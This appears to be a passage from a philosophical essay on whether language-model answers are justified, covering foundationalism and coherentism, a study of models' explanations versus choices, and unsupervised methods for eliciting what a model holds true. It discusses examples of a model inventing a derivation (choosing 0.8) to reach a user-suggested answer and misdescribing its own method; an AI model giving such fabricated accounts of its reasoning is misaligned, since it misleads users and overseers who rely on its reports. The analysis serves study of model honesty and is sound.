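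The people who ran the tests can use this argument, and so can anyone with good reason to trust their report. A user who has only seen chatbots do sums correctly has a weaker version of it. The model usually can't use it, because it has no access to its answers in other conversations, and its training text may describe the performance of earlier models.

If a developer put the test results in the prompt, the model could cite them as a good reason to trust its answer. But if it still added the numbers in the same way, the results would not be an operative ground of the answer. On BonJour's theory, making the argument available would not be enough. The model must also hold its answer because the argument is available. Audi would say that the model needs the test results only to show that its answer is justified. Whatever makes the model good at addition could justify the answer itself.

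### Whether the answers are justified for the model

The table applies three views to the model's own justification for the counterexample, the fitted derivation and the quick sum. It assumes that the states inside the model that guide its answers count as beliefs, and it uses a version of foundationalism that requires basing.

| Answer | Foundationalism | Coherentism without basing | Coherentism with causal basing |
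|---|---|---|---|
| The Jacobian counterexample | Justified if it rests on sound calculation | Justified if it fits the mathematics the model accepts | Justified if some of that mathematics helped to produce it |
| The answer 4, with a fitted derivation | Not justified by the derivation | Justified if the value 0.8 fits everything else the model accepts | Depends on what the theory requires of 0.8 |
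| The sum of 36 and 59, with a wrong account of the method | Justified if the remembered sums are justified, or if reliability is enough | Justified if it fits the arithmetic the model accepts | Justified if the remembered sums helped to produce it |

The Jacobian counterexample is unlikely to have been a lucky guess. Tao points out that a determinant of this kind could have 1,299 nonconstant terms, and the coefficient of each has to be zero. He thinks a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find such a map. Fable probably used some calculation that took account of the determinant, either to construct the map or to test candidates. In either case, the answer would have a good ground, even if nobody outside Anthropic knows what it was.

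The fitted derivation is a problem for coherentists who do not require basing. The claims that the cosine term is 0.8, that 5 × 0.8 = 4 and that the answer is 4 support one another. The coherentist can call the answer unjustified if 0.8 conflicts with other things the model accepts about cosines. Otherwise, the answer counts as justified, even though the model chose 0.8 only to get 4.

Adding a causal requirement does not immediately solve this. The model writes 0.8 before its final answer of 4, so the 0.8 may have helped cause that answer. Kvanvig's proposal requires only that at least one belief that matters to the answer's justification helped cause it, so the answer could meet this requirement. A reasoner could then turn any guess into a justified belief by inventing a premise that supports it and inferring the guess from that premise.

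To prevent this, the coherentist also has to ask what the supporting belief rests on. The model accepts 0.8 only because of the suggested answer, so 0.8 cannot help justify that answer. This need not restart the regress of justification, since the coherentist can exclude supporting beliefs that rest solely on the conclusion without demanding a further reason for every supporting belief.

The suggestion itself might still justify the answer if the user is usually right about trigonometry and the model has reason to think so. In that case, the model would have left out a good ground for its answer and stated a worthless derivation instead.

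On all three views, a belief can be justified without an accurate account of its grounds, so the quick sum, like Wiley's belief about the roadrunner, can still be justified.

### Explaining a setting and choosing one

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tests whether a model that explains its choices well also chooses well. The experiments mainly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In each round, the model read measurements, proposed a hypothesis about what was limiting performance, chose a change and saw the result.

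One task was to tune a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The model chose from 12 changes, such as processing several items of data at once, to make ten small benchmark programs run faster. It got only rough signs of what the hardware was doing. The other task was to tune hyperparameters, the settings that control how a neural network learns. The model chose from 24 changes for a small image classifier and got direct measurements of how training was going. It had ten rounds for each benchmark program and ten for the classifier.

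Chacón Sartori counted an action as successful if it improved the outcome, and an explanation as correct if the measurements changed as the model's hypothesis implied.

| Task | Successful actions | Correct explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler tuning | 72% | 41% | +31 points |
| Hyperparameter tuning | 60% | 90% | −30 points |

The two differences are 61 points apart, with a 95% confidence interval from 33 to 91. In one compiler example, the model predicted that its change would reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor fetches data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%. In one hyperparameter example, the model correctly identified a change of training method as the cause of unstable learning. It then limited the size of each update, but the network's error measure rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

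He concludes that an AI system's understanding requires *integrated justification*, which has three parts. Its reasoning must be internally consistent (coherence), its explanations must track observable causes (grounding), and its actions must come from its explanations (basing). He argues that language models systematically lack basing.

The experiments do not show that the model misreported its grounds for choosing the compiler setting. A model can be wrong about why a setting works and still correctly report why it chose it. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug because she believes it blocks a certain enzyme, but the drug works in some other way. Her explanation is false, but it correctly states why she prescribed the drug. Likewise, the model may have chosen its setting because it expected fewer cache misses. The choice would then be based on the explanation, even though the explanation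 was wrong.

The hyperparameter example fits basing even better. Limiting the size of updates is a natural response to unstable learning, so the diagnosis may well have led to the action, even though it was the wrong remedy. To test whether the explanations produced the actions, researchers could replace the model's hypothesis with a different one and see whether the model chose a different change, as they have done with chains of thought.

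Chacón Sartori also argues that the results count against both coherentism and foundationalism taken alone. His objection to coherentism is that the explanations in compiler tuning were coherent but mostly wrong. But coherentism is a theory of what justifies beliefs, and justified beliefs can be false. He also assumed that the explanations were coherent because the model had to write them in a fixed format. A format can make a model state an observation, a hypothesis and an action, but it cannot ensure that the observation supports the hypothesis. His objection to foundationalism is that correct explanations did not lead to successful actions. But foundationalism is also a theory of justification, and an explanation can be justified even if the action based on it fails.

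He cites BonJour's 1985 book in support of the foundationalist critique of coherentism, but BonJour defends coherentism in that book.

With only two tasks, it is also hard to say why the results differed. The tasks differed in how much the model could observe, but also in how many changes were available and probably in how much established advice its training text contains. Chacón Sartori acknowledges that he has not isolated the cause. In a further test on compiler tuning, which varied how many earlier rounds the model could see, the average rate of successful actions was at most 33%. He doesn't reconcile this with the 72% in the main results.

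The figures still matter to a reader who relies on a model's track record. How well a model chooses settings doesn't show how well it explains them, or vice versa. If the 72% figure holds up, a programmer has some reason to try the model's recommended compiler settings, but the 41% figure gives her little reason to believe its claims about the hardware.

### Using consistency to find what a model holds true

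A track record requires questions whose answers someone already knows. For other questions, researchers have tried using consistency among a model's internal states or its answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) hoped to find what a model represents as true even when it writes something false. They reasoned that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and that few features other than truth have this structure.

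Their method takes a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another. A probe reads the model's internal activity for each copy and assigns it a probability of being true, which we can call p(yes) and p(no). Training adjusts the probe to make this penalty as small as possible over many questions:

penalty = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

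The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe that always outputs 0.5. If p(yes) is 0.9 and p(no) is 0.2, the penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the penalty is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. In one model, examples with wrong answers in the prompt reduced the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the first probe still scored 83.8%.

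However, the penalty does not determine which side is true, because it stays the same if a probe swaps every "true" and "false". Burns and colleagues reported whichever labelling was more accurate, which requires knowing some answers. They suggested using conjunctions to choose between the two labellings. "A and B" is true only if both parts are true, but a probe with the labels swapped would label it true whenever it labelled either part true.

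Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem is much broader than a swap. A probe can track any feature that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of words. It sets p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 for every question with the feature, and the reverse for every other question. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the penalty is 0, the best possible score, even though the probe does not measure truth.

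This is a precise version of the alternative systems objection, because every way of answering the questions can satisfy the consistency test perfectly. The proof shows only that such probes can exist. A given training method might still tend to find one that tracks the truth, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested which probes training finds in practice. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many of the probes learned to distinguish the two words perfectly, and accuracy at judging whether the reviews were positive fell to chance. When they instead added a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again at random, the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion.

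### Coherence among a model's own labels

*Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced, asks for more than consistency. It looks for a set of true-or-false labels that the model can predict from one another. Its score for a set of labels is

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label given all the others) − (number of contradictions),

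where α is a number that sets the relative weight of the two parts. The first part is similar to Lewis's congruence, on which each statement is more probable given the rest. The contradictions might be, for example, two different answers to the same mathematics problem that both have the label "true".

The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes if the score falls, to avoid getting stuck with a poor set of labels. The researchers then train the model on the labels, or show it the labels as examples, and test it on new cases.

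The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of models given human labels or known correct labels, and with that of Burns and colleagues' probe method.

| Task | ICM | Given labels | Probe method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
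| Identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | Not reported |

On the blog posts, people were right only about 60% of the time. The method also worked fairly well when all the initial labels were wrong, because it could correct them later.

The method failed when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The model was asked only which poem was better, and it did no better than chance. This is unsurprising, since it had no information about the researchers' supposed taste. The failure shows that a coherent set of labels may not be the set that someone wants, but it is weaker evidence about whether coherent labels are true, because preferring poems about the sun is no more correct than preferring others.

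Later work gives reasons for caution about these successes. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that showing a model examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. A simple method closed 83–100% of the gap by using the model's own predictions as examples and removing contradictions. Much of the improvement therefore doesn't need ICM's elaborate search. When they ran ICM itself to choose the better reply, its labels' accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

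They also found a flaw in the test on common misconceptions. The rule for removing contradictions used the correct labels, requiring answers with the same correct label to get the same predicted label. For example, one question asked for the biggest European city that does not host its national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all counted as wrong, so the rule forced the model to call all four true or all four false. If the model labelled London false, it automatically got the other three right. This matters because misconceptions are a good test of whether coherence leads to the truth or to what people commonly say.

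Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested harder cases in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They included a method that reuses a model's predictions, which takes less compute than ICM and which they had found about equally accurate, but they did not run ICM itself. In one test, models had to judge whether statements by politicians and others were factually correct. With almost every method, the labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In another test, adding a character's opinion to mathematics problems reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points.

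These results support the alternative systems objection to theories on which coherence alone is enough for justification. Consistency does not rule out any set of labels. Requiring the labels to predict one another narrows the choice, but which set this favors depends on the model's existing associations. A set of labels based on political leaning can be more coherent, by the model's standards, than one based on truth.

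The successes fit Lewis's more modest view that coherence can strengthen an existing connection with the truth. A language model learns its associations from an enormous amount of writing, much of it by people who were describing the world. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) shows mathematically that making a model's behaviour more coherent improves its accuracy if the model already approximates the source of the data well. The model's existing associations then play something like the role that coherentists give to observation.

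A reader who sees only that a model's answers fit together cannot tell whether truth or something else made them fit. She can check whether answers that fit together tend to be true on questions with known answers, but she then has to assume that the same holds for questions whose answers nobody knows.
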